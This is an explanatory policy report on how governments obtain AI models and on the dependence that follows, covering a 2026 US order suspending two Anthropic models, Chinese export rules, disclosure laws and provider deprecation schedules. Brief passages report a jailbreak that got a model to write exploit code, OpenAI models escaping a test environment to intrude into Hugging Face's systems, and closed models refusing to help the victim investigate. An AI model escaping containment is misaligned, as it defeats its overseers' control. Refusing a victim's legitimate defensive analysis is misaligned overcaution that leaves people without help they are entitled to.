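# Which AI uses warrant domestically controlled models and which can rely on foreign ones

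## Ways a country can obtain and run an AI model

A large language model is a computer system that produces text, code or other output on request. Governments use such models for office work, public information, translation and policy analysis. Most countries do not make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and get them from companies in the United States or China on terms that vary considerably. One ministry may send its text to a company's servers abroad, while another keeps a complete copy of a foreign model on machines it owns. Both depend on a foreign company, but for different things. To decide which uses can tolerate that dependence, a government must first establish what the company still controls in each case.

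### Weights, training and access

An AI model is a collection of numbers called weights, which Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to dials. During training, an algorithm works through vast amounts of text and other data and adjusts billions or trillions of these dials until the model can predict what comes next. The resulting weights hold most of what the model has learned. Running a model, also called inference, means loading the weights onto chips and computing a reply, which does not change the weights. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, for instance to improve the model's Khmer or to change which requests it refuses.

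Training a model from scratch takes far more computing than adapting an existing one. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, lists about 6 million chip-hours for Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion weights trained from scratch. A Singaporean team used about 76,000 to adapt a version of Meta's Llama of the same size to Southeast Asian languages. The ratio is rough because the two teams used somewhat different chips. The adaptation needed so few chip-hours only because Meta had already done the first and longer part of the work.

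A model's weights are files, and anyone who has them and suitable chips can run the model indefinitely without contacting the company that trained it. A customer who buys access instead sends requests over the network to the company, which keeps the weights, runs the model on its computers, and returns the replies. The company can refuse the next request, put a different model behind the same name, or record what the customer sent. It has none of these powers over a downloaded copy of the weights.

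Even when a country has a model's weights, the licence may restrict how it can use them. The licence for Meta's first LLaMA model barred commercial use, which Lu and colleagues give as a reason why Singapore trained its first national model from scratch. The weights also do not show how the model was trained. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 95 notable models in 2025. Developers released 80 of them without the training code, and only four with training code that anyone may reuse.

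### Four arrangements

The choices open to a buyer fall into four arrangements, which the table sets out from least domestic control to most.

| | Foreign-hosted service | Licensed local deployment | Locally run foreign model | Domestically trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The provider or its cloud partner | A copy sits in the buyer's country; the provider keeps the rights | The buyer | A domestic institution |
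| Who can switch it off | The provider, its host, or its home government by order | The provider through the contract, or remotely if the installation stays connected; also the local operator | Domestic authorities | Domestic authorities |
| Who can change it | The provider | The provider; the buyer only as far as the contract allows | The buyer, within the licence | The domestic institution |
| Who sees the data | The provider's systems process it | The local operator; the provider if it keeps administrative access | The buyer | The domestic operator |
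| Who knows how the training went | The provider | The provider | The provider, and others only as far as it publishes | The domestic institution |

A foreign-hosted service is the quickest to set up and needs almost no hardware. It was also the most common form of release in 2025, when developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models through a programming interface over the network. However, Lu and colleagues note that the buyer's data leaves government networks and that the provider is responsible for security and availability. Some providers offer options that reduce the concern about data. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers in Europe and Asia store and process their data locally, but this doesn't affect the other rows of the table.

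Licensed local deployment covers a wide range of contracts, and the label on the product is a poor guide to what the buyer gets. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, surveyed what American companies sell to governments under the name of sovereignty. (Their institute, Stanford HAI, takes money from several of those companies, though the brief is hardly kind to them.) They sort the "sovereign clouds" of Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three tiers:

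- The American company owns and operates everything, and adds software controls over where data goes and who can read it. For the purposes of the table this is still close to a foreign-hosted service.
- A local company operates the cloud with American technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales majority-owns, runs on Google's technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French firms, on Microsoft's.
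- The installation has no connection to the company's global network, and security-cleared local staff manage it. The buyers are mostly defence and intelligence agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

In the third tier, nobody abroad should be able to switch the model off, although Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are. Either way, the supplier can decline to renew the licence or to send the next version.

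By June 2026, the OpenAI for Countries programme had 18 initiatives under way, many of them to adapt OpenAI's models to local languages or run them in local data centres. Partner governments cannot inspect or modify the underlying system, and OpenAI has said it does not aim to give countries models of their own.

A locally run foreign model is one whose published weights the buyer downloads and runs on its own servers. In July 2026, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it would publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this would let companies and governments customise the model and run it on their own systems. Lu and colleagues say this route gives the buyer full control over the adapted weights and their deployment. That is true of the downloaded copy, but the provider still decides whether to release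 another version. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that most models described as open-source come without full details of their training or data.

Only a domestically trained model puts that knowledge under the buyer's own law. The clearest example is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained on Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer with 11,000 Nvidia chips. They started from raw data, partly to respect its owners' rights, and published the whole project for others to reuse. The chips were still foreign. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so a country in the last column of the table controls its model but not its hardware supply.

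Lu and colleagues use a different scheme, which other writers have adopted, with seven routes grouped as buy, hybrid and build. Their first buy route, paying per request, corresponds to the foreign-hosted service. The second, a dedicated copy of a closed model, counts as a licensed local deployment if the servers are in the buyer's country. The same is true of the hybrid route of licensing a closed model and fine-tuning it in a secure government environment.

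Retrieval-augmented generation, another hybrid, can be added to any of the four arrangements. Software finds relevant passages in the buyer's own files and sends them to the model with the question, so the model can use local records without any change to its weights. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public agency, uses a version of this to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. The protection it offers depends on where the model runs. If the passages are sent to a provider abroad, the provider's systems process them like any other request.

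The last hybrid is a partnership in which a technology company supplies the model and the hardware stays within national borders. France and Germany announced one in November 2025 with the French developer Mistral AI and the German software company SAP. The model is domestic for France but foreign for Germany, so the questions in the table still apply to Germany's use of it, even though it comes from a friendly neighbour.

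Lu and colleagues use "build" to cover both training a model from scratch and tuning someone else's open model. They define building as strategic ownership and control over how a model develops, wherever the first version came from. Several of them worked on Apertus or on Singapore's SEA-LION models.

### Origin, location and control

That definition separates where a model was first trained from who controls it now, which public debate often confuses. The first version of SEA-LION, from late 2023, was a proof of concept trained from scratch in Singapore, with 3 and 7 billion weights. For the second and third versions, the team stopped training from scratch because frontier models were growing too fast and it could not lawfully gather enough data to keep up. Instead, it took open foreign models, including Llama, and continued their training on Southeast Asian text. Singapore controls these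 later versions despite their foreign origin, because it holds the weights and no company abroad can withdraw them. However, the people who run them do not fully know what went into the foreign base models.

Control of a domestically developed model can also pass to a foreign company. German buyers could treat models from the German developer Aleph Alpha as domestic until the Canadian company Cohere acquired it, as Meinhardt and colleagues relate. An agency that had downloaded Aleph Alpha's open weights still has them, but one that had bought access now has a provider with a Canadian parent.

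The location of servers can be similarly misleading, because a service hosted in Europe may still be subject to American jurisdiction. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS's network, and only staff who live in the European Union operate it. But AWS owns all of it through German subsidiaries, and Meinhardt and colleagues judge that it gives more limited protection from American jurisdiction than the clouds that French partners run. AWS and Microsoft have both promised to bring legal challenges against any order to suspend their services in Europe, which they would not need to do if hosting those services on European servers put them beyond the reach of such an order.

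CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Chinese company Zhipu AI markets "sovereign" infrastructure to foreign governments by packaging Chinese models with hardware on the customer's premises. Customers in countries including Malaysia, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates can host the system locally this way, but they still depend on Chinese technology. In *Sovereign AI*, Singh and Sengupta (2025) similarly note that a rule requiring data to stay in the country does not stop a foreign company from managing it there.

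### Who makes frontier models

Many countries make AI models, but very few make leading ones. According to Stanford HAI, the United States had published 1,618 models by the end of 2025, China 849, and Europe and Central Asia 666. Experts selected 95 models from 2025 as notable for their technical advance, historical significance or citations. American institutions contributed to 50 of these, Chinese institutions to 30, South Korean institutions to five, and French, British and Canadian institutions to one each. Companies produced 87 of the 95, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42.

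The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single capability scale. On that scale, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap then seemed to shrink. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model's lead at 2.7% in March 2026. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, and Axios overstated this result on one skill by declaring the American lead erased. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), Kimi K3 answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessor (46% against 33%), but its hallucination rate, a measure of how readily a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, also rose from 39% to 51%.

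For a country choosing among the four arrangements, the gap between open-weight and closed models probably matters more than the gap between American and Chinese models, because it shows how much capability the country gives up by insisting on its own copy. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. But by CSET's count, Chinese developers hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models, so a government that wants its own copy of a near-frontier model will mostly be choosing among Chinese ones.

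Computing power is as concentrated as the models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. At the end of 2025, five American companies held 71% of the world's total. CSET puts China's share at 15%. China's share is uncertain because smuggled chips may make up about a third of it. On either estimate, all other countries together have only a small share.

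### What governments mean by "sovereign AI"

Governments have this concentration in mind when they speak of sovereign AI. The term has no settled meaning. Some use it to mean self-sufficiency, which Meinhardt and colleagues call practically impossible, and others use it to mean having more say over the parts of the supply chain that matter most to them. Stanford HAI defines it as a state's capacity to decide independently how it develops, deploys and governs AI, and tracks it across five layers: computing infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent.

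Researchers treat sovereignty as a matter of degree because no country they examine is independent in every layer. According to CSET, India builds its own language models but runs much of its AI on American clouds and chips. CSET calls this "partial sovereignty" and argues that it is the norm.

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, turn the idea into a formula. They score a country from 0 to 1 on data (D), computing (C), control of models (M) and fit with local norms (N), and add the scores up with weights that reflect its priorities:

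S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

A government with a fixed budget should then divide it so that the last unit of money spent under each heading produces the same gain in S. Separately, it should open itself to foreign technology until the next step would add as much risk as benefit. The paper assumes that the benefits of openness level off while the risks grow linearly. This nearly guarantees an answer between isolation and complete openness, so the model illustrates the case for partial sovereignty more than it proves it.

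The sum can also mislead anyone deciding about a particular use, because a high score in one area can offset a low score in another. A country with excellent data laws and plenty of chips can look fairly sovereign while its tax office runs on a model that a foreign company can switch off. For the tax office, the table's row on who can switch off the model matters more than the national total.

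## What a provider's home government can order

If a company can switch off a foreign tax office's model, the company's home government can order it to do so, because that government's law binds the company. The government can give this order even if the tax office has done nothing to provoke it.

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of leverage in a 2019 article. Much of the world's financial messaging and internet traffic passes through a few hubs, and they argued that a state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) finds that frontier AI now fits the same pattern. Its hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them.

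Cutting off a customer means that the provider stops answering its requests or stops supplying weights and new versions. Watching means reading customers' prompts and documents and the model's replies. A use can be exposed to one of these risks and hardly at all to the other. A weather office that translates public bulletins handles no confidential material but needs the service every morning. A trade ministry drafting its negotiating position could probably manage without a model for a month, but it would be seriously harmed if a foreign government read the draft.

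### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

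Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Secretary of Commerce. According to Bloomberg in News Times (2026), Lutnick barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence from his department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply.

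Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available. Customers who could use an older model were able to continue after some reconfiguration, but businesses that had built the new models into their working systems lost access mid-task.

The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its own safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had used it to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused the administration's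 request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the government had based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and all of them could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear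 technical grounds. It warned that applying the Fable 5 standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases.

Anthropic is an interested party, but its tests are specific enough for others to check. Who was right hardly mattered to customers abroad, because they lost access to the models before anyone had settled the question.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to a letter seen by Axios and described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. He lifted the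 controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic had trained a new filter for the restored Fable 5. It blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped harmless coding requests more often, sending them to Opus 4.8 instead. When the company announced the settlement, it was still negotiating with the government over Mythos 5 for its international partners. It had also promised to give officials early access to future models with important security capabilities. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick, in his final letter, reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, and set no criteria for doing so.

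### Export law and running models

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter. American export rules normally work through published lists of controlled goods and technologies, but an is-informed letter lets the Commerce Department privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the committee that other departments don't necessarily review these letters as they do licence applications. Customers could not read the terms of the June letter until Bloomberg published it four days later.

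Applying export law to a running service was new. The law fits model weights fairly easily because someone can send them abroad. The Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. But a user of Fable 5 receives only replies, not the weights, and *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review asks whether anything has then left the country.

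The essay concludes that probably nothing has been exported. Under the existing rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released." The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Even compiled software, which someone skilled can partly reverse-engineer, falls outside this part of the law. The provisions Lutnick cited also fit the case poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, yet he applied it to all foreigners.

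Two arguments support the government's position. Someone who sends a model enough questions can train another model on the answers (distillation), so access may leak some of what the weights contain. Individual replies might also count as controlled technology. Just Security argues that frontier models can probably produce technical information that American law already restricts, such as code for missile guidance, and that an adversary would not need the weights to get it. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreign remote access. Its members evidently thought that existing law did not already cover such access.

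Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for his legal basis and evidence. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A legal technology company sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later.

The weak legal basis gives a foreign government little protection. An order with a ninety-minute deadline can take effect before a court rules on it, and Congress could supply the missing authority by passing the bill. The legal argument also helps least when a buyer has a licensed local deployment, because the weights have crossed a border and export law applies to them more clearly than to a hosted service. Washington probably cannot stop a disconnected installation from running, but it can forbid the supplier to maintain or replace it.

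### Contracts, allies and the GPS precedent

Customers had no useful contractual remedy either. Spencer Fane says contracts typically give credits for short technical outages and may let the customer terminate after a long one. An 18-day suspension by government order fell between the two. Clauses that excuse a party from its duties in extraordinary events often cover government action only vaguely. Lutnick's letters also gave the customers of Anthropic's customers no notice or say.

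The firm recommends clauses that require prompt notice, lower fees, help in moving to another model, and proof that a substitute works. A government should ask for all of them. But they can only reduce the harm from an interruption, not prevent one, because no contract can authorise an American company to disobey an American order.

Allies had no exemption at first, and the exemptions that followed went to American institutions. Axios reported that the withdrawal had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president responded publicly that European governments could not rely on a model that could disappear overnight.

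Europe had reacted in much the same way to GPS, the American satellite positioning system. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia restored its older GLONASS network, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that allies will duplicate a capability that one state controls, however friendly, because that state's assurances are never fully credible. They think the problem is worse with AI because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

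The comparison with satellite navigation supports having alternatives more strongly than it supports copying the original. A navigation satellite does the same job for many years, but a model that matches the frontier today will fall behind within months, so an ally that wanted an AI equivalent of Galileo would have to keep rebuilding it.

### American customers and downloaded copies

The June order cut off American customers of Fable 5 as well as foreign ones, though accounts of it usually focus on foreigners. A hospital in Ohio lost access along with everyone in Paris, even though Anthropic was a domestic company running on domestic servers under domestic law. Buying from a domestic company protected nobody, because customers like the hospital had access to the model but no copy of it. A French ministry that rented a hosted model from a French provider would be exposed in the same way,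 but to an order from its own government.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall an open model's weights once they are released. They see this mainly as a danger, because criminals' copies cannot be recalled either, but it is the main attraction for a buyer worried about being cut off.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, was investigating an intrusion into its systems by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, describes how the closed frontier models refused to help because they could not distinguish the victim's analysis of attack code from an attack. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. This allowed Hugging Face to work through more than 17,000 recorded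 events in hours instead of days, and none of the sensitive material left its machines. No government had given an order in this case, but having its own copy of a model let the company keep working regardless of what the providers of closed models allowed.

Governments can still put indirect pressure on users of a downloaded model. In July the US Treasury Secretary said that sanctions and trade blacklisting were possible against Chinese AI companies that the administration believed had distilled American models. Sanctions would not delete a copy in Jakarta or Nairobi, but they might make it harder to buy support from the Chinese provider or to run its models on an American company's cloud.

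### Whether China could withhold future models

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing's intentions matter at least as much as Washington's to a buyer that wants its own copy. In July 2026, The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* relayed a Reuters report that China's Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most capable models. The talks covered both closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released.

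On 16 October, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, then formally proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports, with comments open until 15 November. Effective immediately and until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the ministry before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license its use there, even if the export has already begun.

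The ministry's spokesperson explained the reach of the draft to the state news agency Xinhua, as reported by Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*:

- Installing a model that contains restricted technology on local systems abroad counts as an export, with easier terms if the company uses its own overseas cloud.
- Serving the same model over the network, through a programming interface, an app or a website, does not.
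- Technology that is already public, including through open-source release, stays outside the controls.
- New open-source releases would get an automatic licence, more or less on application.

The two governments control nearly opposite things. Lutnick's order stopped people abroad from using a model on American servers, while the Chinese draft exempts that kind of use and covers models that leave China. A country that buys a packaged local system from a Chinese company, as customers in Malaysia and Kenya have done, could need Beijing's permission for its next installation or upgrade, while a neighbour that sends its data to China keeps its service. The draft therefore restricts the arrangement that gives the buyer more control and spares hosted access, which would leave Beijing able to use both of Farrell and Newman's powers.

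So China could withhold future open-weight releases, and if the draft becomes final, the ministry could do this by no longer granting licences automatically. For now, the policy leans towards openness. On 22 October an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The spokesperson also promised easier terms for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. As with Lutnick's list of trusted partners, the exporting government decides who qualifies.

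Models with strong hacking abilities are the most likely to be kept in their home country. The draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Uren doubts that Beijing will long tolerate open release of such models, since anyone can remove their safeguards, and he suspects that the present supply of highly capable open models is coming to an end. That is a guess, and the October draft is milder than he expected. A government can still sensibly plan for the supply to end by relying on the copy it already holds and not counting on the next release.

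### Lost revenue as a restraint

Providers earn money from foreign customers and want to keep them. Some buyers conclude that the danger is mostly theoretical, because a country that cut off its customers would wreck its own industry. Events in June partly support this view. Rozenshtein observed at the time that both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to have its best products offline. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, expected the order to boost open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

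The prospect of losing revenue gives a company reason to keep its models running, but the government made this decision. Anthropic stood to lose money immediately and switched the models off anyway, because the alternative was prosecution. Lost sales probably help explain why the ban lasted only 18 days, but they did not prevent it, and an 18-day outage is long enough to do harm in some uses.

The June order was also unusually disruptive for the United States, because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans. The next one may be less so. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals and prepare to block or reroute them. As such checks spread, a government will be able to cut off foreigners and leave its own voters connected.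 A narrower order, against one ministry or one small country, would cost a provider almost nothing in sales, so the prospect of lost revenue would protect large customers much better than small ones.

A government can also restrict a model before its general release, when it has no customers yet. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. A presidential order of 2 June had set up voluntary government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler what would make the next company cooperate, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A foreign government that only receives a new model late suffers no outage and has no grounds for complaint under its contract.

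### Orders to disclose data

A provider's home government can obtain a customer's data without interrupting the service, and the customer may never learn of it. The American law that worries other governments most is the CLOUD Act of 2018, which Chatham House describes as a power to compel companies headquartered in the United States to give access to data they store at home or abroad. The statute applies to data in a company's possession, custody or control, regardless of where the server is. Investigators need legal process such as a warrant, and the company can contest it in court. The Canadian government warned in a November 2025 white paper that such claims by another jurisdiction put its sovereignty over data stored in Canada at risk.

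China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. It requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Chinese officials have said companies don't have to break other countries' laws to comply, but the text makes no exception for data held abroad, and a Chinese company has little chance of fighting a request in an independent court. According to Chatham House, companies that store data in China must also enable the state to access it.

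What either law can reach depends on what the provider still holds or can get at under each arrangement.

| | An American order to the provider | A Chinese order to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-hosted service | Stored prompts, files and replies, in any country | The same, and more easily if the data sits in China |
| Licensed local deployment | Whatever the provider can still reach, such as logs or support access | The same |
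| Locally run foreign model | Nothing, because the provider holds no data | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Domestically trained model | Nothing, because no foreign provider is involved | Nothing, for the same reason |

The last two rows assume that the servers belong to the government or to a domestic company. If a ministry downloads an open model and runs it on machines rented from an American cloud company, investigators can send their order to the cloud company instead.

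How much customer data a provider can be ordered to disclose depends partly on how long it keeps the data. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it could detect and study jailbreaks. This was a sound safety reason, but a government order could reach the retained data. In the June settlement of a dispute over cutting customers off, the company also agreed to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. These notifications give the government more information about what passes through the company's systems, though far less than every customer's prompts would.

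Local hosting helps only as far as it removes the provider's control, so servers in Frankfurt run by an American company give no protection from the CLOUD Act. A local operator using American technology offers more protection, provided the American supplier has no administrative access. A disconnected installation offers still more, because the provider has no way to fetch the data, even if ordered to.

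Encryption protects data well in transit and in storage, but usually not while a model is processing it. If only the customer holds the keys, a provider that receives an order can hand over only encrypted files. But a model cannot ordinarily compute on encrypted text, so the prompt has to be readable on the machine that runs the model, at least for the seconds it takes to reply, and whoever controls that machine could in principle record it. Some chips can now hide a computation from the server's operator. This reduces the risk, but the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, usually another American company, and the software that verifies the protection. For material that a foreign government must not read, it is safer to run the model on machines that no foreign company administers.

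## Who decides when the model changes or is retired

Government orders rarely cut off access to a model, but providers routinely retire old versions to free chips for new ones. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company's public list of retirement dates, gives this reason. A tax office that rents a foreign model will therefore usually lose the exact version it tested within a year or two, even if the two governments are on good terms.

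### From release to shutdown

The provider releases each version under a name, which often includes a date. A customer can request that exact name every time, which is called version pinning, or use a general name, such as one ending in "latest", and let the provider decide which version the customer gets. Google switched its "latest" name for the fast Gemini models to a new preview version in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. An office that used the general name got a different model after each switch without changing anything itself.

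Even when a customer pins a model version, the provider can still change its safety filters or the software that runs the model without having to tell anyone. When the provider later announces that it is deprecating the version, it normally sets a shutdown date and recommends a replacement. After that date, requests for the old version either fail or go to another model.

| | Foreign-hosted service | Licensed local deployment | Locally run foreign model | Domestically trained model |
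|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a new version | The provider decides | The provider decides; the buyer can usually decline to install it | The provider decides whether to publish; the buyer decides whether to download | The domestic institution decides |
| Unannounced changes | The provider can make them | The provider can make them if the installation stays connected | Only the buyer can make them | Only the domestic operator can make them |
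| Pinning | The buyer chooses, but only until shutdown | The buyer chooses, for as long as the licence runs | The buyer chooses, indefinitely | The domestic operator chooses, indefinitely |
| Deprecation notice | The provider sets it | The contract sets it | The provider may end support, but the copy still runs | The domestic institution sets it |
| Shutdown | The provider decides | The licence decides | The buyer decides | The domestic institution decides |

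Lu and colleagues say that one advantage of a dedicated private copy over a shared service is that its version does not change unexpectedly. The last column assumes that the ministry holds a copy. If the ministry only rents the national model over the network, the domestic institution decides when the model changes or is retired.

### Notice periods and lifetimes

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews (early trial versions). It reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Google's release notes for the Gemini API, its service for developers, show notice periods ranging from a month to none for several recent models.

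| Version | Released | Notice given | Shutdown or rerouting | Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
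| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Gemini API) | 17 June 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Gemini API) | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Gemini API) | 13 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks |

Customers sometimes get less notice than the stated minimum. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and the remaining versions of GPT-4o, half of what it promises for general models, and its schedule lists no safety or compliance reason. Anthropic has kept to its minimum but now seldom exceeds it. It gave six months' notice for some older models in 2025, but all five of its notices in 2026 ran for 60 to 62 days. It says it will not retire each of its current models before a stated date, typically a year after release.

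Google's practice is the most awkward for customers who have tested a particular version. After deprecating a model on the Gemini API, Google often sends requests for it to a newer one, so the customer's software keeps working and the customer may not notice the change. In September 2026 Google wrote that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Six weeks later it deprecated two of them, and from 1 December it sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and charged the newer model's prices. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, also carries a warning that the replacement for Gemini 4 Argon may reason for longer on complex tasks, which can increase the bill and the waiting time.

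The recommended replacement can change too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended that GPT-5 users move to GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-November, less than a month before GPT-5's retirement, the company was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. An agency that had spent the summer testing GPT-5.6 Sol could still use it, but that model was already becoming outdated.

When a provider retires a model, the versions fine-tuned from it disappear too. A country that has paid to adapt a closed model to its language can't transfer the adaptation to the next model and has to repeat the training. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs. It was due to shut its tool for testing models on 30 November 2026, so customers who had built their test sets there had to move those as well.

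### Pinned versions on other companies' clouds

Many governments buy models through a cloud company, which may retire a model on a different date from the company that trained it. Microsoft plans to offer generally available models for 18 months. Its schedule therefore lists GPT-4.1 for retirement on 14 October 2026, three months before OpenAI's shutdown date.

On Amazon's Bedrock service, AWS gives six months' notice for most models and 45 days for others. Only the dates on AWS's information page for each model apply. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's terms, including their exceptions for safety and compliance, and AWS sets no minimum period of its own for it. Under the older rule in AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, every model stayed available for at least 12 months after launch.

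Some customers can pay to keep an old version longer. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a blog post for people studying for an AWS exam, describes a period of extended access to certain older models at a price the provider sets. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the provider charged $6 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $30 per million output tokens, double its launch price.

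Microsoft's cloud for American government agencies offers three settings for model upgrades. The customer can take a new version when it becomes the default, take one when the old version is retired, or turn off automatic upgrades. According to Microsoft, a deployment with automatic upgrades turned off returns errors once its version is retired. This setting protects an agency from an untested replacement, but leads to an outage if the agency has no other model ready.

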